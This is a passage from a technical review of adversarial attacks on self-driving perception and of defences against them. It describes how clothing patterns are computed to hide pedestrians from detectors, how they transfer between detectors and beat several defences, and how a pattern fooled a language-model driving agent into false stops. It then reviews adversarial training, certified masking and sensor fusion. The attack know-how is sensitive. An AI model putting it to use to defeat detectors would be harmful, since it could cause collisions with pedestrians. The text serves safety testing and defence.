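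Separating the effect of the person from that of the printed sign takes four basic versions of the scene: one with both, one with only the person, one with only the sign, and one with neither. The stopping rates here are invented.

| Scene | Cars that stop |
|---|---|
| Person in a plain shirt | 30% |
| Person in the stop-sign shirt | 80% |
| Plain shirt on a stand | 0% |
| Stop-sign shirt on a stand | 70% |

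In this example, the print raises the share of cars that stop by 50 percentage points when a person wears the shirt and by 70 points when nobody does, so the cars are mostly responding to the print. If the plain shirt had also stopped 80% of cars, and neither shirt had stopped any when hung on a stand, caution about the person would better explain the stops. The stand should not look like a human body, because the detector may then mistake it for a person.

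Further controls can show more precisely what the detector responds to. A plain red shirt tests the effect of colour, and a red octagon without the word STOP tests colour and shape together. Having the person turn round hides the print without changing their position. All these tests should take place away from real stop signs, crossings and anything else that would normally make the car stop, with permission and a safe place for the person to stand.

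The length of the stop is another clue to whether the car is responding to a stop sign or a pedestrian. At a stop sign, a car should halt briefly and continue when the way is clear, while a car yielding to a pedestrian may wait until the person moves away or clearly isn't going to cross. A car that keeps detecting both a sign and a person could do either. The car's object list would settle the question much faster, since it would show whether the software had placed a stop sign at the man's chest.

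Ignoring every sign near a person would be a bad fix, because road workers and school-crossing guards hold up real stop signs. A test of any fix should include a person holding a real stop sign on a pole, and the car should fail if it doesn't stop.

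## Testing pedestrian detection with patterns designed to defeat it

Clothing can also carry an adversarial pattern, computed to make a detector miss the person wearing it. Since 2019 researchers have published many such patterns, several with success rates above 90%. Most of these rates come from tests of general-purpose detectors on single images, and each study defines success differently. A tester has to check what a rate measures before applying it to a car.

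### How a garment lowers the person score

Much as with a sign, the designer looks for a pattern that lowers the detector's "person" scores on average over many views. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) pick the box that best fits the person and adjust the pattern to lower that box's score. If the score falls below the threshold, the detector misses the person.

A pattern can also make the detector misplace its boxes. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine this with lowering the detector's scores and disrupting the step that removes duplicate boxes. A test may count a misplaced box as a missed detection, although a car might still brake for it.

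It is less clear which visual cues the patterns disrupt. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most reliable patterns break up the local outlines of the body. This fits the shuffled-picture experiment described earlier, but the search can exploit any cue a detector uses, so the explanation may differ between detectors.

Cloth is harder to use for these patterns than a sign, which is a flat, rigid plate that drivers mostly see from the front. A shirt folds and stretches as its wearer walks, an arm can cover part of it, and a print on the chest disappears when the person turns around. The same shirt also hangs differently on different people.

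### Simulating cloth and viewpoint

Researchers address this by computing the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. A program poses the model in a scene, sets the camera position, light and background, and runs the detector on the image. It calculates how each part of the garment affected the detector's score, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats the process with another scene.

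The simplest way to imitate folds is to warp a flat picture of the pattern. More elaborate methods simulate the fabric as it hangs, bends and touches the body. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated fabrics from light and soft to heavy and stiff over whole walking sequences. On real video, clothes made from the resulting pattern hid the wearer in 86.2% of frames, compared with 56.6% for clothes made from a pattern computed without the fabric simulation.

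### From small patches to whole outfits

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces these patterns to a small printed patch that Simen Thys and colleagues introduced in 2019. Such patches work mainly when they face the camera. An adversarial T-shirt followed in 2020, with a pattern designed to work despite some warping of the cloth. In 2022, researchers covered whole garments with a repeating pattern so that some of it was visible from every side. In 2023, researchers used three-dimensional models to compute patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage. Most of the designs from 2025 and 2026 cover both shirt and trousers.

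### What the success rates count

Wang, Long and colleagues report that their camouflage succeeded against the detector YOLOv5 in 97.5% of simulated images. Success means that the detector missed the person in a single image, since the success rate and the share of people found always add up to 100%. The backgrounds were driving scenes altered to show sun, rain, dusk or night, but the person was a computer model pasted into them.

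Zhang, Hu and colleagues filmed real clothes and counted them as successful in a frame if no "person" box both scored above 0.5 and overlapped the hand-drawn box by more than 0.5. By this rule, a confident box around only the wearer's legs would probably count as a success, even though a car that received the same box might well stop.

Zhou and colleagues use two measures. The first is the share of frames in which the person's score is below 0.3 or the overlap is below 0.1. The second is the share of clips in which both values stay below those limits in every frame. They tested their designs on the detector YOLOv3, with these results.

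| Measure | Simulated video | Real clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames hidden | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| Whole clips hidden | 73.6% | 39.6% |

Moving from simulation to real clothes reduced the success rate per frame by less than 9 percentage points but nearly halved the success rate per clip. The rate per clip is more relevant to driving, because a car has many chances to detect a pedestrian. If frames were independent, an 86.2% chance of success in each frame would keep a person hidden throughout a clip of only 20 frames about 5% of the time. The actual rate per clip is much higher, so the failures evidently cluster. The person stays hidden throughout some clips and is detected repeatedly in others.

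### Distance and angle

As distance increases, computed patterns lose detail and the detector usually makes more of its ordinary errors. Wang, Long and colleagues tested random camouflage as well as their own design, so readers can separate the two effects. The table shows how often the detector missed the person in simulated images.

| Distance | Computed camouflage | Random camouflage | Difference (points) |
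|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79 |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 63 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 42 |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 29 |

At 9 metres, more than half of the misses would probably have happened with random camouflage too. The published comparison doesn't include plain clothes, so we can't tell whether the random camouflage caused those misses or the detector struggled with the simulated figures. Trouble with the simulated figures is more likely, because ordinary camouflage had almost no effect when the researchers filmed real people. Their computed camouflage still had a success rate above 90% in most directions around the wearer.

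These distances are short for a car. In the earlier example, braking from 30 km/h on a slippery road took 22 metres. The real-world trials that Yan, Hu and colleagues describe resemble traffic even less, with a small patch 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera and no more than 30 degrees off centre. Testers should report the person's height in pixels as well as the distance, because a sharp car camera may record as much detail at 20 metres as a small test image shows at 8.

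The camera's height matters too. Zhou and colleagues simulated cameras 4 metres from the person and angled down at 40 to 70 degrees, and Huang and colleagues designed their clothes for cameras mounted high above a road. A windscreen camera is almost level with pedestrians and often films them from the side as they cross. In the trials by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, most of the protected detectors did best from the side, probably because less of the pattern was visible.

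### Transfer to other detectors

An outsider rarely has access to a carmaker's network, so the risk depends partly on whether a pattern designed on one network also works on others. Zhou and colleagues computed their pattern on YOLOv3 and tested it on four other detectors. The table shows the share of frames in which the pattern hid the person.

| Detector | Simulated video | Real clothes |
|---|---|---|
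| YOLOv3, used in the design | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% |

In simulation, Deformable DETR seemed almost as vulnerable as YOLOv3, but it did much better with real clothes. A tester who relied on simulation would have overestimated how well the patterns transfer to this detector.

Other patterns transfer less evenly between detectors. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an outfit designed to hide people from drones. The version computed on Faster R-CNN hid the simulated person from two other detectors in 95.6% of cases, but from YOLOv3 in only 40.3%. A second version, computed on YOLOv8, hid the person from that detector's successor, YOLOv9, in only 13.6% of cases. An average over these detectors would be a poor guide to the risk for any one of them.

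Yan, Hu and colleagues measured transfer with average precision, the score out of 100 used earlier for sign readers. They treated each detector's detections in the unaltered images as correct, so the starting score was 100 by definition. Their patches reduced it to below 45 for every pairing of eight detectors. This doesn't mean the patches had a 55% success rate, because average precision also depends on false detections and on how the detector ranks its boxes.

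Using a different type of camera may not prevent these failures either. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) reports that black-and-white patterned clothing evaded a detector that uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of complete images.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suspected that defences looked effective mainly because researchers had tested them on small patches. They first tried patches of different sizes against a defence called FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network. With small patches, the protected detector's average precision stayed above 53, compared with 37 without the defence. When they made the patch's edges 50% longer and computed it on the protected detector, the defence no longer helped. Large patches computed on the unprotected detector still left the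 protected one above 60, so a large patch defeated FNC only when it was designed with the defence in place.

They then made several sets of shirts and trousers. They computed the patterns for one set to defeat the ordinary Faster R-CNN detector, and those for another to defeat three versions of it at once: the ordinary one, one with FNC, and one with adversarial training (training on images altered to cause errors). Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle 4 metres from a camera. The rates below are the shares of frames in which the detector missed the wearer, as judged by the overlap rule described earlier.

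| Defence | Clothes computed on the ordinary detector | Clothes computed on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| FNC (limits strong internal signals) | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| LGS (smooths sharp detail) | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| IDBD (filters areas dense with detail) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| SAC (finds and removes patches) | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| APE (finds and limits unusual signals) | 92.2% | 94.5% |
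| UDF (adds a protective frame) | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi (finds and repaints detailed areas) | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard (finds patches) | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training appears to do very well in the first column and much worse in the second. A tester who tried only the first set of clothes would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. The second set also worked against seven defences that were not used to design it. But all seven protected versions of Faster R-CNN, so the experiment is stronger evidence of transfer between defences than between detectors.

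A defence tuned to small patches might fail against a whole patterned outfit, which gives the pattern's designer far more area to work with. Many defences also look for a small, unusual region and suppress it, which works if enough of the person remains visible. If the unusual region is all of the person's clothing, suppressing it removes most of the evidence that a person is there.

A defence may also fail to recognise clothing as a patch. Attacks using these two sets of clothes and two others succeeded exactly as often against SAC and NAPGuard as against no defence, probably because the defences left the images unchanged or changed nothing that affected detection. SAC had the opposite problem in simulation, where it lowered average precision from 88.5 to 48.5 on clothes with a harmless random texture, probably because it removed the clothes and much of the person with them.

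Simulation also poorly predicted how the defences would rank against real clothes. Of the nine, Jedi had the highest average precision against simulated clothes from the second set, but came fifth against the real ones.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on these defences, but the exact rates are less certain. Each matches a whole number out of 128, so it probably comes from about 128 frames of two people. The published results for real clothes also include no rate for a plain or randomly patterned outfit.

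### Tests with a driving system

Missing a pedestrian in one frame matters less if the car tracks people across frames, and lidar or radar may detect the person anyway. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of tracking in a simulated car with a camera-based detector, tracker, planner and controls. The researchers digitally added T-shirt patterns to real footage and measured how often each detector missed the wearer in each five-metre band of distance. The simulator then randomly dropped detections at those rates.

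They compared an existing adversarial T-shirt with a redesigned version. The redesign targeted the distances between the point where the detector could first find the person and the last point where the car could brake in time. The table shows the number of collisions in ten runs.

| Speed | YOLOv3, existing shirt | YOLOv3, redesigned | YOLOv5, existing shirt | YOLOv5, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
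| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 5 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 8 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

A faster car has to start braking further from the pedestrian, where the pattern works better. The existing shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv5 in 17% of frames at 10 to 15 metres but in 72% at 25 to 30 metres. At 25 mph the car could still stop after the detector found the person.

These results show that a pattern can defeat tracking, at least in a simulation without lidar or radar. The collision rates are hard to interpret because the published comparison didn't include a plain shirt, and some detectors may have missed a distant pedestrian whatever the person wore. Dropping frames independently could also understate the pattern's effect, since it makes long runs of misses rarer than they would be on a real road.

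Two other simulations used complete driving agents. In *Driving into Danger* (2023), a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes caused a driving network that combines camera and lidar data to speed up and hit the pedestrian. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Deception* that the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car. This made the pattern unusually large and steady in the image.

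In their own experiment, they tried to create a false stop sign instead of hiding a person. They computed a pattern within a picture of a flower that resembled a stop sign in colour and shape, and tested it on SimLingo, an agent that uses a language model to interpret camera images. The car never stopped for a false sign in ten runs when one pedestrian wore the pattern, whether standing or walking. It did stop in five out of ten runs when two pedestrians each wore half of the pattern and kept pace with the car.

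The controls greatly weaken this result. The same two pedestrians stopped the car in three runs out of ten when they wore the unaltered flower, and in one when they wore plain shirts. If the computed pattern had the same effect as the flower, a gap at least as large as five stops to three would still appear about two-thirds of the time. The evidence that movement matters is stronger, because no arrangement of standing pedestrians caused such a stop.

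Huang and colleagues report that their clothes also worked against Sparse4D, a model that combines images over time into a three-dimensional scene. This is closer to the perception software of a modern car, but their scenario was roadside surveillance. There appears to be no published test in which a complete real car drove towards a person or dummy wearing a pattern computed to hide them. The patterns' success rates against detectors therefore can't be converted into a collision risk for any car on the road.

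A track test could fill this gap with the dummy and measurements already used for reflective clothing. The most useful control would be an outfit made from the same print, cut into small pieces and shuffled, which would serve the same purpose as the random stickers on signs. Testing plain clothes of the same average brightness would show how the car ordinarily performs. If the car brakes late only for the computed pattern, the next step is to check the logs for what the lidar or radar detected.

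### What the patterns can and can't measure

Computed clothing is a convenient way to make the camera's detector fail on purpose. The tester can then check whether the tracker keeps a person it has already detected, and whether the other sensors are enough to make the car brake. Computed clothing is also useful for comparing software versions if the tester computes a new pattern for each version. The result for adversarial training shows that an old pattern can make a new version look much safer than it is.

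Some companies see a practical use for such tests. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with people who test automated driving, practitioners rated simulated clothing attacks as highly relevant. They had seen systems miss all or part of a pedestrian because of clothing colours, for example when the person blended into the background, but they did not say how often this happened.

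Testers can't use a computed pattern's success to estimate how often ordinary clothes cause detection failures, because the pattern, unlike ordinary clothes, was selected by a search for its effect on the detector. For that estimate, they need a sample of what people actually wear, in realistic proportions and in the light and places where the car will drive.

The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. In an invented example, detector A misses 95% of people wearing a computed pattern and 0.5% of people in ordinary clothes, while detector B misses 60% and 2%. B is more resistant to the pattern, but it misses four times as many people as A when nobody is wearing it.

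## Reducing the failures

The right remedy depends on which failure the tests found. Training a detector on more photographs of faded signs won't stop a printed shirt from fooling it, and training it to resist the shirt may make it slightly worse at finding ordinary pedestrians. Most teams would try training first, because it doesn't change the car's hardware or the time the software takes to process each image.

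### More photographs of rare conditions

The obvious way to improve a network that does badly on partly hidden signs is to train it on more of them. For *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) had volunteers photograph signs in city streets. They collected 5,746 images of 26 types of sign, some in full view and others behind branches, billboards and other objects. A network trained on 11,000 images of fully visible signs read 95% of visible signs correctly but only 64% of partly hidden ones. It did worst when more than half of the sign was hidden. Two other networks, whose training included real hidden signs, reached 96% and 99%.

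These results support collecting real examples, but the true gain is probably smaller than 35 points. The figures come from different network designs, and the later tests may have included fully visible signs. The researchers also don't report keeping all photographs of each physical sign in either the training data or the test data.

The main difficulty is finding enough photographs of hidden signs. One type of sign had 1,243 and another had seven, so the researchers used only 12 of the 26 types. A company with cars on the road can search more efficiently by saving images whenever the map shows a sign but the camera detects none. Searching only for low-scoring boxes would miss the worst cases, in which the detector hardly responded.

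### Simulated damage

Simulation can supply as many rare signs as the team wants, and Sielemann and colleagues note that many researchers use synthetic images for this purpose. It also takes little time. *TigAug* (2025) describes a tool that adds weather and camera effects to pictures of traffic lights in 0.88 seconds per image, plus 36 hours to retrain a detector. The effects cut the detectors' mean average precision by 39.8%, and retraining then raised it by 67.5%. A starting score of 100 would fall to about 60 and then rise to about 101, so retraining seems to have made up the whole loss.

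This result can't show how much retraining would help in real rain, because the training and test images contained the same kinds of simulated effect. Gimaletdinova and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of visible signs with squares, stripes and other objects pasted over them, then tested the networks on real hidden signs. They identified between 55% and 82% of the signs correctly. Training on visible signs alone had given 64%, so such crude simulation may have helped very little. More realistic damage, mixed with real photographs, would probably do better.

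Another approach is to search for the simulated damage that does the most harm and train the classifier on it. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) trained an image generator on 2,272 damaged signs and 2,257 undamaged ones, then varied the cracks, fading and dirt until a classifier made a mistake. On one collection of signs, the simulated damage fooled a small classifier 96% of the time. Retraining the classifier with such damage on half of its training images cut that rate to about 50% and also improved accuracy on clean signs.

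The search behind the remaining 50% tries up to 450 versions of the damage on each sign and stops when one fools the retrained classifier, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all worn signs would fool it. The improvement on clean signs is a better reason to use the method, since most defences against deliberate attacks make ordinary performance slightly worse.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the same idea to computed patterns. Yan and Yin give its basic objective, and Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, add a mask that confines the pattern to part of the image:

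min over θ of E[ max over ‖mδ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + mδ), y) ].

The symbols are the same as in the earlier formula for designing a pattern, and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The inner step finds the pattern δ that increases the network's error most. The outer step adjusts θ to reduce the error on the altered image. Training repeats both steps, so each round uses new patterns that exploit the network's current weaknesses.

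A network trained with the min-max objective can lose some accuracy on clean images. Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.1 on clean images and 5.0 on the worst patterns, while network B has 0.3 and 1.0. Ordinary training would select A, but min-max training would select B because its loss on the worst patterns is lower, even though its average loss on clean images is higher.

Li and colleagues place a patch at a random position on about half of the objects in each training image. They divide the patch into 64 squares and alter only the half that most affect the detector's error. They also add very faint noise to the whole image. They reuse calculations that training needs anyway, so their method takes nearly the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

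The table shows average precision for detecting people, out of 100. The attackers had full access to each detector. The patch test used photographs, and the clothing tests used computer-generated people.

| Training of the detector | Clean photographs | Small patch | Clothes with a repeating pattern | Camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
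| With patches and faint noise (PBCAT) | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on small square patches alone gave scores of only 1.6 and 0.8 against the two kinds of clothing, so the training also needs the faint noise. Bigger patches don't replace the noise, since the score against the repeating pattern fell from 50.8 to 24.6 when Li and colleagues doubled the patch's side length in a related version. They suggest that large patches destroy too much of the object for the network to learn anything useful.

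The benefit also depends on the detector. After the same training, DN-DETR, a detector with a different design, scored 56.8 against camouflage clothes but only 16.8 against the repeating pattern. Attackers can also target the trained network, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues did with the clothes that defeated several defences.

A loss of 0.8 points on clean photographs is small, but it could matter because nearly all the pedestrians a car meets wear ordinary clothes. The team should check that the new version doesn't miss more of them, especially at night.

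### Checking the image for suspicious patterns

An input check looks for a pattern and suppresses it before the detector processes the image. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wavelet transform, which measures differences between neighbouring areas at several scales. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 has large differences at the finest scale, while a plain grey sleeve has none. The software blurs the areas where the differences exceed a threshold.

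On its own, the check is weak against an attacker who knows the threshold and keeps the pattern's contrast just below it. This attack reduced an ordinary detector's score against a small patch to 58.8. Adversarial training helps with faint patterns, so Zhang, Chang and colleagues combined it with the check. With both, the lowest score in the same test was 88.0. Over four kinds of patch and clothing, the average was 68.7, compared with 33.4 for the adversarially trained detector alone.

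The combination requires much more computing because it runs the detector on four versions of each image. It also lowered the overall score on a general collection of 80 kinds of object from 0.374 to 0.349, a relative loss of about 7%. Small objects are particularly at risk, because the software can mistake the outline of a distant person for a suspicious pattern and blur the whole figure. Merging the results from all four versions reduces this risk.

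A check that uses strong contrast to detect attacks could also react to harmless things, such as the digits on a speed-limit sign or the reflective strips on a road worker. Before using such a check, a team should repeat its sign and safety-clothing tests with the check switched on. Otherwise, a defence against a rare attack could worsen a failure that track tests have already found in production cars.

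*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images and found that attacks designed against a specific defence could overcome most of its protection. It also found that how well a defence located patches was a poor guide to its effectiveness, and that a better measure was whether the detector still found the object under attack.

### What a certificate guarantees

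A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the output for a particular image, whereas experiments can't rule out a better attack. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced a method that works with any image classifier. The software blanks out part of the image with a mask, classifies the rest, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. If the masks are large enough and close enough together, at least one will completely cover a sticker, wherever it is.

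Suppose a sign's image is a strip of 10 cells, and a sticker can cover at most two neighbouring cells. The required width of a mask, as *PatchCURE* (2023) explains, is

m = p + s − 1,

where p is the width of the sticker and s is the distance from one mask position to the next. With p = 2 and s = 3, each mask is four cells wide. Mask A covers cells 1–4, mask B covers 4–7 and mask C covers 7–10. Any two neighbouring cells lie completely under at least one of them.

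To certify a clean 30 sign, the tester classifies it under A, B, C and the pairs AB, AC and BC. If all six outputs are "30", the proof applies to this image. An attacker could then put a sticker over cells 5 and 6 to make the classifier output "80".

| Mask | Is the sticker visible? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80 |
| B | No | 30 |
| C | Yes | 80 |

Because the answers disagree, the software checks the minority answer, which came from B, by testing B and A together, then B and C together. B still hides the sticker, so the pictures are identical to those from the clean sign and the answer is "30" both times. The software accepts "30", although "80" had more votes.

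The attacker could instead try to make "80" the minority answer, appearing only under A. But adding B would then hide the sticker and produce "30", so the software would reject A's inconsistent answer and return the majority answer, also "30".

The guarantee covers one sticker up to the chosen size, on an image that passed the test when clean. It doesn't cover a bigger sticker, mud or fading, and extending it to several stickers requires more masks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that certification requires the correct label, so the share of certified test images only estimates how well the method will protect signs on the road. *MRCert* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a method for certifying images that already contain a patch.

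Road signs are unusually hard to certify because one mask can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 from an 80. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used 36 masks on images from the German benchmark. They couldn't certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test with an ordinary small classifier. They then trained classifiers on images with two of the masks applied, favouring masks near the centre. The table shows their results for ResNet50, with a square patch covering 2.4% of the image.

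| Training | Correct on clean signs, no masking | Correct on clean signs, with masking | Certified | Correct on patched signs, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

Without masking, the ordinary classifier read 76.6% of the patched signs correctly, so adding the defence without the special training slightly lowered accuracy. The 85.7% figure may be too high, because Saxena and colleagues designed the patches to fool only the classifier, not the masking procedure. On these test images, the worst-case accuracy for patches of this size must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%.

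On a sign 60 centimetres wide that fills the image, a square covering 2.4% of the image is about 9 centimetres across. The proof would not cover the sets of several stickers that fooled classifiers in earlier experiments. The method also needs 36 to 666 classifications per image. If they ran one after another at a millisecond each, a car at 60 km/h would travel 11 metres during the longest check.

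All this applies to classifying a sign that the car has already found. For detection, *DetectorGuard* (2021) defines certified recall as the share of real objects that provably withstand any patch meant to hide them, within stated limits. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses masks to certify detections without knowing the patch's size or shape. Li and colleagues judge that certified methods still handle only very small changes and run slowly. These methods are especially unsuited to patterned clothing, because a mask that hid a whole outfit would also hide most of the person.

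Randomized smoothing gives another kind of certificate. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the size of change that can't alter this answer as

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. A sticker that changes a tenth of the 2,700 values in the earlier example by 0.5 has a size of 8.2, about 25 times too large. This certificate suits faint changes over the whole image and is of little use against stickers.

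### Comparing frames, cameras and surroundings

Glare or a pattern may affect one view of a sign more than another, so a car can compare several. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine two forward cameras. One has a 50-degree field of view and covers distances up to 50 metres, while the other has a 25-degree view and covers 10 to 200 metres. The software simplifies both images to remove fine disturbances, then uses the camera whose answer has the lower entropy,

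H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the score for class i. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the score. Finally, the software takes a weighted vote over five to seven frames.

On road video with disturbances such as glare, rain and dirt, mean average precision rose from 70.2 to 79.8, and the share of disturbances that caused an error fell from 37.4% to 18.2%. The comparison between cameras reduced this share from 27.3% to 23.6%, and the vote then reduced it by a larger amount, to 18.2%. When attackers targeted the defence itself, the share was 26.4%, so a little over half of the improvement remained.

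Choosing the camera whose output has the lowest entropy can fail badly. Suppose one camera's output for a faded 30 sign is 52% "80" and 43% "30", while the other's is 90% "80". The software uses the second output because its entropy is lower, although it is just as wrong. Computed patterns often cause confident errors like this. A safer rule would treat any disagreement between the cameras' outputs as a reason for caution.

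Voting over five to seven frames also takes about 0.17 to 0.23 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 3 to 4 metres. The system did poorly in combined rain, fog and darkness, and when more than about 55–60% of a sign was hidden. Joshi and colleagues photographed only 15 of the disturbances in the real world, and some of their published figures are inconsistent, so the gains are approximate. Like spatial memorization, voting does little against mud that causes the network to err in every frame.

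Software can detect false signs that look right in isolation by checking their surroundings. GhostBusters, a system from 2020, uses four small networks to check whether a sign is in a plausible place, has a realistic surface, reflects a normal amount of light and shifts naturally between frames. A fifth network combines their results. The system was a response to experiments in which a Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road and stopped for a stop sign that appeared for half a second in a video advertisement.

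GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the false signs in its test without rejecting any real ones. It cut the success rate of projected signs against seven detectors from at least 81% to below 1%, and took 1.2 milliseconds per sign. The real signs came from night drives through a city, and the false ones from projections onto nine surfaces. The test images came from the same drives as the training images, so GhostBusters could perform worse elsewhere. A well-made counterfeit on an ordinary pole could also pass all four checks, while a real stop sign held by a road worker might fail the location check.

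### Lidar and radar

Lidar and radar can detect a person whose clothes have confused the camera, but the benefit depends on what the software requires before it brakes. In a hypothetical example, the camera misses 10% of people, the lidar misses 5%, and their errors are independent. Software that brakes when either sensor detects a person would miss 0.5% of people, while software that requires both to detect the person would miss 14.5%.

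| Rule for braking | People missed | Effect on false braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.5% | Adds the false detections of both |
| Both must agree | 14.5% | Removes nearly all false detections |

If the car brakes only when both the camera and the lidar detect a person, it misses more people than it would with the camera alone. One compromise is to slow down when either sensor detects something in the car's path and brake hard when both do. Bad weather can weaken both sensors at once, so braking when either one detects something would help less than the table suggests.

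For signs, lidar can confirm that there is a plate on a pole, and perhaps that it has eight sides, which helps against an image projected onto a wall or shown on a billboard. Lidar usually can't distinguish a 30 from an 80, and it would not detect a solid counterfeit. A second camera is a better backup for the printed message, but Joshi and colleagues estimate that their arrangement adds about $400 to $600 to the price of a car's sensors.

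### Responding to doubt

If the software can estimate the probability of each reading, the car can take the harm from each possible error into account. For example, the faded 30 sign scored 52% for "80" and 43% for "30". If driving at 80 in a 30 zone causes 20 units of harm and driving at 30 in an 80 zone causes one, the expected harm is 0.43 × 20 = 8.6 for choosing 80 and 0.52 × 1 = 0.52 for choosing 30. The car should therefore follow the lower limit, even though the higher one is more likely.

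As with the choice of threshold, this works only if the scores are close to true probabilities, so the team should use degraded images to correct the scores separately for each condition. Running several networks and measuring how much they disagree can also help, but not when they all miss the same sign, as happened in the NIST drive described earlier.

A missed detection is harder to handle because the detector produces no bounding box whose uncertainty can be measured. The car needs other warnings, such as a dirty lens, low contrast across the image, a sign that appears on the map but not in the camera's output, or a lidar object that no network can classify.

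The simplest response is to slow down. By the earlier braking formula, a car on a slippery road needs 61 metres to stop from 60 km/h but only about 31 metres from 40 km/h. Slowing also gives the camera more frames and a larger image of the sign before the car has to act. But a car that slows for shadows obstructs traffic, so the tester should count unnecessary slowing as well as missed signs. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing.

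A driverless car can also ask a remote human for help. This suits a car that has stopped at an unusual scene, but it is too slow when a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. The human can also be wrong, as the remote agent was about the school bus in Austin. For a decision as serious as passing a school bus, the car could stay stopped until a second person agrees. Testers should include wrong, late and missing answers in the trials, because the fallback needs to work even when the remote human makes a mistake or doesn't respond in time.

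When a driver-assistance system is unsure of its reading of a speed-limit sign, it can display no limit, which at least prompts the driver to look. Emergency braking cannot rely on the driver in this way, because the driver may not have noticed the pedestrian.

### Inspecting and replacing signs

No software can recover a message that has worn off a sign. In the United States, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national rulebook for signs and markings, sets minimum levels of retroreflection for signs in use. Zhang, Owor and colleagues reproduce these levels, which are given in candelas per lux per square metre and express how much light returns towards its source for a given amount of incoming light.

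| Sign | Minimum retroreflection |
|---|---|
| White on red, such as a stop sign | White 35, red 7, and white at least three times red |
| Black on white, such as a US speed limit | White 50 |
| Black on yellow or orange | 50 for large signs and bold symbols, 75 for smaller signs with text or fine symbols |
| White on green, beside the road | White 120, green 15 |

The ratio matters for stop signs because the red is often a transparent ink over white reflective material, and the background returns more light as the ink fades. A stop sign that measures 60 for white and 25 for red exceeds both separate minimums, but its ratio of 2.4 is too low. At night its letters would stand out poorly against the background.

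US road authorities must use an inspection or replacement method designed to keep signs above these levels, but the rule doesn't require every sign to meet them at all times. The levels come from research on what human drivers need. A carmaker can use them as test conditions, since a sign that barely passes can legally stay on the road.

Europe has no common table of this kind for signs in use. The standard EN 12899-1 covers the performance of new signs, and national authorities decide when to replace worn ones. Under Directive (EU) 2019/1936, member states must pay attention to whether both people and driver-assistance systems can detect and read signs and road markings, but the directive doesn't set a numerical minimum.

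Inspecting signs is expensive because staff have to drive around at night or hold an instrument against each one. Zhang, Owor and colleagues tried to automate it with a camera and lidar on a vehicle. They used VLMs to describe each sign's visible condition and the strength of the lidar's return to estimate its retroreflection. The system flagged 68 of 462 signs, or 15%, for immediate replacement because they reflected too little light.

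That share should not be read as the proportion of signs below the legal minimum. A sign at 60–99% of the required level received a middling score, and only those below 60% counted as urgent. The lidar estimate is also uncertain. It uses the formula

R = −285.9 + 392.3ρ,

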